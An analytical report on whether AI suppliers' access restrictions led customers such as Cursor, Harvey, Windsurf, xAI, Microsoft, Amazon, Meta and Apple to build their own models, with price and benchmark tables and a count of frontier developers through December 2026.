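Apple's break with Google Maps is the closest of these cases to a large customer leaving an AI supplier that competes with it. The iPhone had used Google's map data since 2007. Google also made Android, the main competitor to the iPhone's software. Google never cut off Apple's access, but from 2009 it kept its best maps feature, spoken turn-by-turn directions, for Android phones.

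Between 2009 and 2011 Apple bought three small mapping companies. It licensed road data from TomTom and other suppliers, and released Apple Maps in September 2012. Despite about three years of preparation and more money than almost any other company, Apple produced a map that put towns in the wrong place and had no public transport directions of its own. Nine days after the release its chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised and suggested that customers use competitors' maps while Apple improved its own. Scott Forstall, the executive responsible for the iPhone's software, left the company soon afterwards.

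Apple's users suffered much of the harm, but only briefly, because Google released its own iPhone map app in December. Apple could withstand a weak start because maps were one free feature of a phone that people bought for many reasons, and because it could make its own app the default. A company that sells a coding tool has much less protection, because the model is most of what its users pay for and they can move to a better tool the same day.

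Apple became a lasting competitor in maps, so the case supports the claim that a supplier can provoke a customer into building a rival. Apple began with other companies' data, much as an AI customer might begin with an open-weight model. It did not announce until 2018 that it was rebuilding the map from data it had collected itself, and it finished the United States in January 2020, more than ten years after it bought its first mapping company.

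## Companies that build products on other firms' models

Windsurf and Cursor, which sell coding tools, and the AI developer xAI are among the companies that feature most in this debate. All three had their own models before a supplier limited their access. If the restrictions had pushed them to build, the models should have appeared afterwards. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, adopted its own model although no supplier had cut it off.

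| Company | What it built | Restriction | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | SWE-1, May 2025 | Anthropic cut most of its Claude capacity, June 2025 | The model, by about three weeks |
| xAI | Grok models from 2023; a coding model, August 2025 | Anthropic blocked its staff from using Claude, January 2026 | The models |
| Cursor | Composer, October 2025; Composer 2, March 2026; Grok 4.5 with SpaceX, July 2026 | OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that supply would end on 12 November, then reversed the decision on 2 December | The models |
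| Harvey | Research on open-weight models from about February 2026; Tenet, August 2026 | None aimed at Harvey; the general shutdown of Fable 5, June 2026 | The research, by about four months |

The order of events does not show whether restrictions led companies to build their own models, because a company may build in anticipation of a restriction or after watching a supplier restrict someone else. Cursor had good reason to worry about its own access when Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a close competitor, and it released Composer less than five months later. But Cursor had been adapting open-weight models since at least May 2024, when it described a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had trained to apply code edits quickly. These companies' behavior after they regained access is better evidence of what they wanted.

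### Windsurf

Windsurf released its SWE-1 model on 15 May 2025. The company said SWE-1 came close to the leading models on Windsurf's own tests and cost less to run than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reduced Windsurf's access to Claude about three weeks later.

SWE-1 did not make up for Windsurf's lost access to Claude. Windsurf offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount, looked for Claude capacity at other hosting companies and let users connect their own Claude accounts. In July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Windsurf's new owner, Cognition, released SWE-1.5 in October, which it made by post-training another developer's open-weight model. Within weeks Windsurf made Claude its default again, so it still preferred Claude to its own models for most work once it had access.

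### xAI

In January 2026, xAI's engineers lost access to Claude in Cursor. Co-founder Tony Wu passed on Cursor's explanation that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. In a memo, he predicted that losing access would push xAI to develop its own coding tools.

By then xAI had been pretraining its own models for more than two years and had released one for coding, Grok Code Fast 1, in August 2025. Because xAI was already a developer, the restriction could only change what it worked on. It may have done so, since xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed in February, had a coding tool called Grok Build by June. But Anthropic and OpenAI were already earning a great deal from coding tools, which gave xAI enough reason to enter the market even without the restriction.

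xAI also had a more pressing problem than its engineers' access to Claude. The venture investor Tunguz wrote that weekly use of its models had fallen 90% from its peak by April 2026, and that Anthropic was processing more than 100 times as much. Cursor had millions of users but depended on its competitors' models. Tunguz saw a deal between the two as a way for each to get what it lacked.

### Cursor and SpaceX

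The two companies announced that deal in April 2026. According to The American Bazaar, it gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for their joint work. Cursor would contribute its product and its reach among expert programmers, and SpaceX would provide Colossus, a training supercomputer equivalent to a million H100 chips, which is within the range Epoch AI estimated for Google DeepMind. No coding-tool company could have rented that much computing from its own revenue.

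SpaceX decided in June to buy Cursor with shares, and said the two companies had been training a model together for a few months (Fortune, 2026). They released Grok 4.5 in July. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared it to Anthropic's Opus models.

SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor closed on 14 August, and two weeks later OpenAI used its right to cancel its contract with Cursor after a change of owner. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed but said it would not supply Cursor with future models, including one called Astra.

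OpenAI was probably worried about distillation. Musk had acknowledged that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Cursor could generate many such outputs on the tasks a coding model needs to learn, though IDC said nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing the models. OpenAI would still have let programmers use its models in Cursor through their own API accounts, which makes it easier to see who is sending which requests.

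Losing OpenAI's models was a limited threat to Cursor, which said they handled only about 5% of its user traffic. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that, hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would add computing capacity to support Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had restricted Windsurf and xAI, but it was now expanding service to a company in the same group as xAI. IDC suggested that Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computing capacity explained the difference. If so, whether a supplier restricts a competitor depends partly on what the competitor can offer in return.

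IDC also expected OpenAI's withdrawal to give SpaceX a stronger incentive to improve Grok, the mechanism that critics of restriction describe. But SpaceX was already investing heavily in Grok, and the withdrawal never happened. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, immediately said the company was talking to OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build, which offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the deal strengthened protections around how its models and their outputs can be used, and credited technical progress by both companies' teams. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirmed the reversal.

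If OpenAI kept to its notice, Cursor went without the newest OpenAI models for some weeks or months but kept access to the older ones. Cursor still wanted a competitor's models, and negotiated to keep them, even though its owner trained frontier models. Grok may well have helped Cursor in those negotiations, because OpenAI knew that Cursor could use it instead.

### The price of Composer 2

The high price of its suppliers' models gave Cursor a simpler reason to build its own. In June 2025 Cursor replaced its monthly allowance of 500 requests with a dollar allowance for model use, because new models were using far more tokens on long tasks. Many customers ran out sooner than they expected, and in July Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

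Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 in two versions, so reports differ on its output price. The standard version cost $2.50 per million output tokens. The fast version, the default, gave the same answers sooner and cost $7.50. The last column of the table assumes nine input tokens for each output token and ignores discounts for repeated input.

| Model, March 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Mixed price, per million tokens |
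|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, standard | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.70 |
| Composer 2, fast | $1.50 | $7.50 | $2.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $3.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $7.00 |

Composer 2 cost as little as $2.50 to Claude's $25, but users who kept the default paid 30% as much as they would have for Claude. Cursor could therefore offer a usable coding model well below its suppliers' list prices, which it could not have done by reselling Claude. These are the prices Cursor charged its users, so they do not show how much Cursor itself saved.

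When a supplier is also a competitor, it is hard to separate cost completely from access as a reason for a customer to build its own model. Tunguz noted that Cursor's dependence on such suppliers squeezed its profit margins. High prices are different from access restrictions, though, and Cursor would have had a reason to build its own model even if every supplier had promised never to cut it off.

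### Harvey's margins

Harvey is the clearest case of a company building to cut costs, but it has not published its margins and declined to comment on its finances. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people, that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so those costs rose from about $0.50 to about $1.50 per dollar of revenue. An update to Harvey's AI agents in March had sharply increased use, and the company said its token use had grown twentyfold during the year. Both OpenAI and Anthropic charged for that use on top of subscription fees.

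Harvey's margin became positive again after it released Tenet, a version of Kimi K3 with further training on legal work, in August. The exact margin is not public. Tenet probably explains only part of the recovery. Bloomberg's sources also credited other changes in how Harvey used AI, and Harvey called Tenet a research preview and said it needed more computing to bring the work into production.

A company in Harvey's position could cover its direct costs by moving only part of its work to a cheaper model. Harvey reported that another of its post-trained models extracts data from documents at roughly a tenth of the cost of the strongest alternatives. If models were the company's only direct cost, moving 37% of that spending to a model a tenth as expensive would cut direct costs from $1.50 to $1.00 per dollar of revenue, bringing the gross margin to zero.

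Training Tenet was cheap by the standards of model developers. Harvey and its partner Fireworks used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or about 216,000 chip-hours. Even at $6 per chip-hour, the computing would have cost about $1.3 million, a small fraction of what MiniMax or Z.ai spent on final training runs. That excludes what Harvey paid for legal experts, failed experiments and salaries.

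The training data consisted of about 1,750 simulated assignments. Each gave the model a file of documents and a short request like one a law firm partner might write, and another model graded its work against a checklist that averaged 50 points. On assignments held back for testing, Tenet met every point almost twice as often as Kimi K3 did. The gain was 9 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 10% to a little under 20%, so Tenet still missed at least one point in most assignments. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but the test results make it believable.

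Harvey began researching open-weight models before its costs became unmanageable. The company wrote in August that it had spent the past six months on this work, so it began around February, before the March update and four months before the export-control directive. One of its two goals was to let law firms train and own specialised models, so control mattered to Harvey, at least as a selling point. Its announcement reported improvements in quality and cost and did not mention the risk of losing a supplier.

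### Other companies that built

Several other companies are making similar choices, according to Constantin. Abridge, which sells software for doctors, is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights. Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, sends 80% of its queries to its own models. Ramp, a financial software company that raised $750 million in June, is considering training models for the first time, an idea that its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said "made absolutely no sense a year ago."

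Ramp's interest became public after the June restrictions, so Ramp is the best candidate for a company that reacted to them. But Constantin attributed the interest to rising model costs. A post-training experiment would also cost a company with that much money very little, so Ramp could try one without being very worried about restrictions.

Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, warned European buyers throughout July that closed models give their suppliers too much leverage, citing Windsurf as an example. Mistral sells open-weight models, so Mensch benefits from that fear. According to *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian summary of the Bloomberg report, Matt Kraning, a partner at Menlo Ventures, took the opposite view and thought that owning a model would often give a company only the appearance of independence. Menlo is a large investor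 in Anthropic.

Kraning has a point about where the models come from, since Harvey built Tenet on Kimi K3 and its specialised tools on other Chinese models, and Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Both will probably depend on Chinese developers for their next base model as well. Licences can also impose conditions. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* noted that Kimi K3's licence contains a threshold of its own, and that a European law firm using Tenet would rely on documentation that originates in Beijing.

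### Companies that changed supplier

Other customers switched to another supplier. The largest case followed OpenAI's decision to block API traffic from China and other unsupported countries from 9 July 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) immediately offered free tokens and help with switching, and Microsoft kept selling OpenAI's models to its own Chinese customers. An application company in China could replace its supplier within days. The restriction helped these rival developers by sending them customers, but all three were already training models.

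In January 2026 Anthropic stopped users of OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, from running it on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, though they could still pay for Claude by usage. OpenAI responded by letting its subscribers use their ChatGPT plans in OpenCode. OpenCode's makers did not need to build their own model because another supplier wanted their users.

ByteDance's coding tool Trae lost access to Claude in November 2025, after Anthropic decided to stop serving Chinese-owned companies. Trae gave its paying users extra requests and continued to offer other models. ByteDance released a coding model about a week later, too soon for the cut-off to have prompted it.

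The law gives little help to customers whose supplier cuts them off. Since September 2025, European cloud customers have been able to change providers on two months' notice, but Constantin pointed out that the rules don't protect customers whose provider decides to stop serving them. Nobody has ruled on whether these rules cover access to AI models.

### How many trained a frontier model from scratch

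Of the companies in the table, only xAI has trained frontier models from scratch by itself, and it was doing so before Anthropic blocked its staff. Harvey chose post-training and kept buying Claude. Windsurf used other suppliers and a small in-house model until its access returned. Cursor post-trained an open-weight model, then sold itself to a frontier developer.

Composer 2 is a borderline case. Cursor built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but left this out of its announcement, and acknowledged it after a programmer noticed the base model's name in Composer 2's identifier. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. By his figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's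 general-purpose model becomes its provider if the change takes roughly a third of the original training compute. Composer 2 would be at about nine times that threshold, whereas The Next Web thought post-training like Harvey's almost certainly falls well short of it.

Cursor had clearly become a serious developer, with a trained team and a large computing budget, but it was not a frontier developer because it still relied on Moonshot for the pretrained model. It then trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceX. This did not add a new frontier developer, because xAI was already one.

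The purchase may still affect how many companies stay at the frontier. xAI had plenty of chips but was losing users, and Cursor gave it many programmers to sell to and learn from. IDC found in September that Grok 4.6 had gained meaningful adoption in Cursor and that the industry underestimated it. If xAI would otherwise have dropped out of the leading group, the deal preserved a frontier developer. OpenAI's restriction could not have caused the deal, because SpaceX and Cursor agreed on it four months before OpenAI gave notice.

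## Cloud and platform companies with in-house models

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple could each pay for a frontier programme out of their own revenue, unlike Harvey and Cursor, and all four also buy or resell other developers' models. It therefore matters more in their cases whether a restriction came before the decision to build.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. It sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and uses them in its own Copilot assistants. For years its contract with OpenAI also limited what it could build. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as a person, and capped the computing power it could use to train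 a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business, called this "a big limitation" for a company of its scale. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the ban more narrowly, as covering AGI built with OpenAI's research, but the cap alone would have made it very difficult to build a frontier model.

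The contract also put Microsoft's access to later OpenAI models at risk. OpenAI's board could decide by itself that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft might then have lost the right to later models, though it would have kept the ones it already had. Microsoft therefore faced the risk that critics of access restrictions describe, but it could not respond by training a frontier model.

In April 2025 Suleyman told CNBC that Microsoft did not need the most advanced models of its own, because it was cheaper to follow three to six months behind others. He also called self-sufficiency essential in the long run. Following was the only strategy the contract allowed, so his remark about it is poor evidence of what he would have chosen without the cap.

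On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and an independent panel must confirm any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI (Windows Central, *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI*). Microsoft also holds a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Nine days after the announcement, Microsoft's Suleyman launched a team to build "superintelligence", AI that would surpass people, and said it would work at the absolute frontier.

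Microsoft began its frontier effort after the agreement had both freed it to build its own models and given it less reason to fear losing OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed in 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI still applied, but the companies later dropped the AGI clause, and Microsoft kept building. The earlier cap was probably the main thing holding it back.

Defenders of the claim can plausibly reply that Microsoft asked for the freedom to build its own models because it feared dependence on OpenAI. Suleyman said in November 2025 that Microsoft had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year, so that work began under the old clause. On this reading, Microsoft is the best example of a rich customer that wanted its own models because it relied on a supplier. But the risk came from a clause that Microsoft had agreed to and OpenAI never used.

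The old contract also resembles suppliers' bans on training competing models. Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, kept to it and stayed out of frontier pretraining until OpenAI agreed to new terms. A ban that a customer respects can therefore limit the number of frontier developers. But OpenAI had to offer a great deal in return, including a licence to its technology, which ordinary customers do not get.

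### Microsoft's models of 2026

Microsoft's target date hardly moved after the restrictions of June 2026. In November 2025 Suleyman told Axios that frontier models were "a good year or two" away (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*). The following April he set 2027 as the target for reaching the state of the art (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027*, 2026). By then he had hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the research institute AI2, and the team had released its first models, for speech and images. In August Farhadi still told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission.

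In October Microsoft finished pretraining MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 80 billion of them at a time. The run took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. That is about 14.6 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $88 million at $6 an hour. Denain and Wu estimated that the final run took 10% to 23% of research computing at other developers. If the same was true at Microsoft, its computing bill for the whole effort would be between $380 million and $880 million, which it can easily afford but Harvey could not.

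Suleyman told staff that the model beat the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). In November he published MAI-Base-2's score on OpenAI's own test of how well a model predicts text. It scored 0.819, and lower scores are better. GPT-4 had scored about 0.91 and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). This time Suleyman said only that his model was "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had by then released the GPT-6 family. Microsoft has come close to the frontier in pretraining, but a pretrained model still needs post-training before it can compete as a product.

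OpenAI may have helped Microsoft build MAI-Base-2. Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had privately compared its model with OpenAI's and hinted that it had special information about OpenAI's models, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's technology, though it has not said how much of it it used. A customer that had lost access to OpenAI's models would have had neither the information nor the licence.

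Microsoft has also restricted its own staff's use of Claude. Huxiu relayed reports that in May 2026 Microsoft began cancelling most internal Claude Code licences and steering programmers to its own GitHub Copilot. On 10 June it limited employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data-retention rules, so the export-control directive two days later affected Microsoft's programmers less than those of other customers.

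By November Microsoft was selling its models mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the coding model MAI Code 2 has 98% of the quality of GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. These figures cannot both refer to list prices, because GPT-6.1 Sol costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, so 40% of its price is 20% of Opus's. Microsoft was probably comparing the cost of finished tasks, in which case Opus used about four times as many tokens as Sol. The saving is large on either measure, and it helps Microsoft both in selling models to others and in running coding agents for its own products.

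### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon has tied itself to Anthropic, its main model supplier, by investing in it. It has committed up to $33 billion, including a $25 billion deal in April 2026, and Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. Amazon's investment is about eight times what Anthropic spent on computing to develop models in 2025. A company that mainly feared depending on Anthropic could have put that money into its own models. Amazon instead bought a stake in Anthropic, and recorded a $16.8 billion gain from it in the first quarter of 2026.

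Amazon has also trained its own models throughout. It introduced its Nova family in December 2024, six months before Anthropic cut off Windsurf. Amazon marketed the second generation on its price relative to performance, and offered a service that let companies add their own data early in Nova's training (Amazon, 2025). The Decoder reported that one set of independent tests cost $662 to run on Nova 2.0 Pro, compared with $817 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and $1,201 for Gemini 3 Pro, but Nova still trailed the leading models.

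In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on models and chips, acknowledged that its models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, but hoped Amazon would be among the leaders within a year. He spoke around the time of the directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly triggered, according to The Next Web. Amazon is therefore a poor example of a customer that an unexpected government order pushed into building its own models.

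The month after the directive, Amazon stopped developing most of its Nova models, including its largest, and moved people and chips to a group called Frontier Model Research, which was to build one flagship model. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* traces the change to December 2025, when DeSantis took charge and began to concentrate on fewer models. Amazon had also closed an 80-person laboratory in San Francisco. The old models had cost too much to run for the revenue they brought in, and cheaper rivals were taking customers.

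### Ergo

Amazon released its flagship model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time. Amazon trained it from scratch and published the weights. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) compares it with other models on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, from retail to chip design. Amazon kept these tasks out of the training data. The table shows results on two of these private tests and on DeepSWE, a public coding test. Scores are the percentage of tasks each model solved at the first attempt.

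| Model | Weights | Amazon's AI SWE test | Amazon's Ultra Long Horizon test | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 85.3 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 80.8 | 44.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 78.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 | 20.5 | 74.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6 | 13.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, older | 55.3 | 7.3 | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, older | 40.8 | 5.7 | 60.1 |
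| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Open | 28.1 | 1.2 | 56.6 |

Ergo scored higher than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a public test. On Amazon's private AI SWE test, it failed 35% of the tasks, against 15% for Opus 5.5, and on the longest tasks Fable 5.2 solved three and a half times as many as Ergo. The private results are better evidence because developers can train on problems that resemble a public test, and because DeepSWE barely separates the top five models, which are within seven points of each other. Amazon also chose the private tasks from its own work. If that choice favoured any model, it was Ergo, so the deficit is probably real.

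DeSantis called Ergo "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but ahead of the best from a few months earlier, which roughly matches its scores. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, quotes the remark and gives Ergo's price on Amazon's cloud as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. With nine input tokens for each output token, Ergo costs $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $2.80 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

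Amazon said it published the weights because its customers wanted control. DeSantis said at the launch that customers wanted "a competitive open model from a partner they trust", and mentioned their concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Access restrictions raise the last of these concerns, so they may have encouraged Amazon indirectly, by giving it customers who wanted a model nobody could take back. Chinese chipmakers gained from American export controls in a similar way.

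Other causes could have produced the same demand. Some customers wanted an American open model because they distrusted Chinese ones, and a supplier's restrictions do not affect that distrust. Millward also cites a Capgemini survey in which 59% of senior executives said AI spending had significantly exceeded their budgets, by 24% on average. On a service run by the data company Databricks, open-weight models' share of traffic rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. That rise came after the June directive, but also after the release of Kimi K3 and while budgets were under pressure.

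The restrictions are more likely to have influenced Amazon's decision to publish Ergo's weights than its decision to build the model. Amazon had been training models for years and had planned since December 2025 to concentrate on fewer of them. Publishing the weights of a finished model takes little work, so Amazon could have decided to do it quite late.

### Meta and the Gemini rationing

Meta was already developing its own models when it became a large customer of Google's, and it has published its Llama models since 2023. It used Gemini to find harmful posts and scams because Gemini did this better than Llama, according to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. Other Google customers also faced limits, though less severe ones, according to the Financial Times account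 relayed in Sultan's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026).

In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. He put Alexandr Wang in charge after Meta had spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI (The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026)). When Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, it said the laboratory had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems (Arab News' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026)), so the work began in about July 2025, some eight months before Google's limits.

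Zuckerberg's stated reason was ambition. He told investors on 30 July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Denies Report It’s Considering Google AI Models for Ad Business*. Meta denied a report that it was considering buying more from Google while building its own models.

One of Meta's decisions does coincide with the rationing. In March 2026 Meta set up a second AI engineering group to work alongside the laboratory and supply it with data. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bet on the laboratory. Those observers could not have considered Google's limits as a cause, because the limits were still secret. But the new group's main job was to improve models that Meta was already training.

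Meta's known responses to the limits were modest. It asked staff to save tokens and moved more work from Gemini to Muse Spark. The Next Web thought the rationing had sped up this shift. The lost capacity therefore led Meta to make more use of a model it had already built.

Google probably limited Meta's access because it was short of chips. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April that the company was "compute-constrained" and that its cloud revenue would otherwise have been higher (Nusca, 2026, *Google*). Google also agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour, nearly four times the highest rent that Denain and Wu assumed for an H100-class chip. The SpaceX chips may be newer and the price may include other services, but Google would not need to pay so much for extra capacity if it only wanted an excuse to hold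 back a rival. Google has not published how much it limited its own products, which would be the best check on its motive.

### Apple's choice to buy

Apple has trained small models since 2024, many of them to run on its phones. In January 2026 it announced a multi-year agreement with Google to base its next generation of models on Gemini, including those behind a more capable Siri. Apple said it had evaluated its options and found Google's technology the most capable foundation. It reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what Anthropic spent on computing for model development in 2025.

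Apple's experience with maps gave it good reason to distrust Google, but it chose Google again for a more important product. The agreement gives Apple some protection, because the companies said its AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and its own private servers. Google also pays Apple far more than it receives under the agreement to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, about $20 billion in 2022 according to evidence in an American antitrust case. Cutting off Apple's AI would endanger that arrangement.

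### Why the builders built

Outside sales, which count for more in the break-even rule than the risk of a cut-off, explain much of the difference between these companies. Microsoft and Amazon already sell models to large numbers of business customers through their clouds, so they can sell a good model of their own as soon as it is released. Apple, which does not sell access to models, bought access to another company's model. Meta fits this pattern less well because it sold little AI when it began its new programme. But it can use a model in products that reach billions of people, and it has since introduced paid subscriptions and AI agents for businesses.

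The wish to cut costs explains the cheap models better than the expensive ones. Microsoft and Amazon both advertise lower prices, and MAI Code 2 could save Microsoft a lot of money on routine coding. But a company that only wanted lower bills could post-train an open-weight model, as Harvey did, instead of pretraining one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The chance to use its own chips is a strong motive for Amazon to build models, but a weak one for Microsoft, which pretrained MAI-Base-2 on Nvidia chips. DeSantis based his plan to catch up partly on Amazon's Trainium chips. Ergo runs on them at more than 400 tokens a second, or 2,200 with a new companion chip, so every customer that tries the model also sees how fast the chips are. Amazon earns money from Trainium whichever model runs on it, including Claude, so it can profit from Ergo even if Ergo does not beat Claude.

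Bargaining power is harder to test, because nobody publishes the discounts that companies get by having an in-house model. Microsoft's OpenAI licence runs out in 2032, and Microsoft will be in a better position to negotiate what follows if it has its own model near the frontier. But its stake in OpenAI, about 27% after the October 2025 agreement, weakens the motive, because each dollar it bargains off its payments costs it up to about 27 cents as a shareholder. Amazon has a similar conflict with Anthropic.

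Fear of dependence is still a reasonable explanation for part of Microsoft's effort. Suleyman and Farhadi both spoke of self-sufficiency. The old contract gave them reason to seek it, and so does the licence's expiry in 2032, which Microsoft would need several years to prepare for even if OpenAI never restricted its access. But a known expiry date differs from the sudden restrictions of 2025 and 2026. Microsoft and Meta had set up their superintelligence groups, and Amazon had begun to concentrate its model work, before Google rationed Gemini or the US government issued its directive.

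## Whether the number of frontier developers has grown

Microsoft and Amazon each finished a very large model in the autumn of 2026, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if its model comes close to the best one. There is more than one reasonable way to define "close", and whether the number of frontier developers has grown depends largely on the definition chosen.

### A rule for counting

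A workable rule counts a company as a frontier developer if it pretrains its own models and its best public model trails the leader by no more than a stated number of months. The lag is the time since another developer first released a higher-scoring model. At the end of 2025, for example, xAI's best model was Grok 4, which scored 146.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 147.1, so xAI was 8.5 months behind.

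Epoch AI has published scores on this scale for models released up to 13 August 2026, which covers both late 2024 and late 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

The December 2026 count also needs other sources. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured lags in almost the same way but used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

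Google was also about three months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Fable 5.1. Meta was probably just under six months behind. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48, slightly below the 50 of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June.

| Longest lag allowed | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 | 3 December 2026 |
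|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 months | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 months | 9 | 8 | 10 or more |

At the end of 2024 OpenAI alone had the lead. Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft and xAI were all 3.6 months behind, because OpenAI's first reasoning models had beaten their best scores in September. Alibaba, Meta and Mistral were six to eight months behind. A year later Google shared the lead with OpenAI, Anthropic was 4.8 months behind, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were about nine months behind.

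In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI led, with Google and Moonshot about three months behind and Amazon and Meta just under six. SpaceX, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were within a year of the leaders. The placement of these last four is the least certain, because the newest comparable scores for some of them date from August. In September Artificial Analysis ranked SpaceX just behind Meta and ahead of Moonshot, so the number of developers within six months of the lead, counting the leaders, might be seven rather than six.

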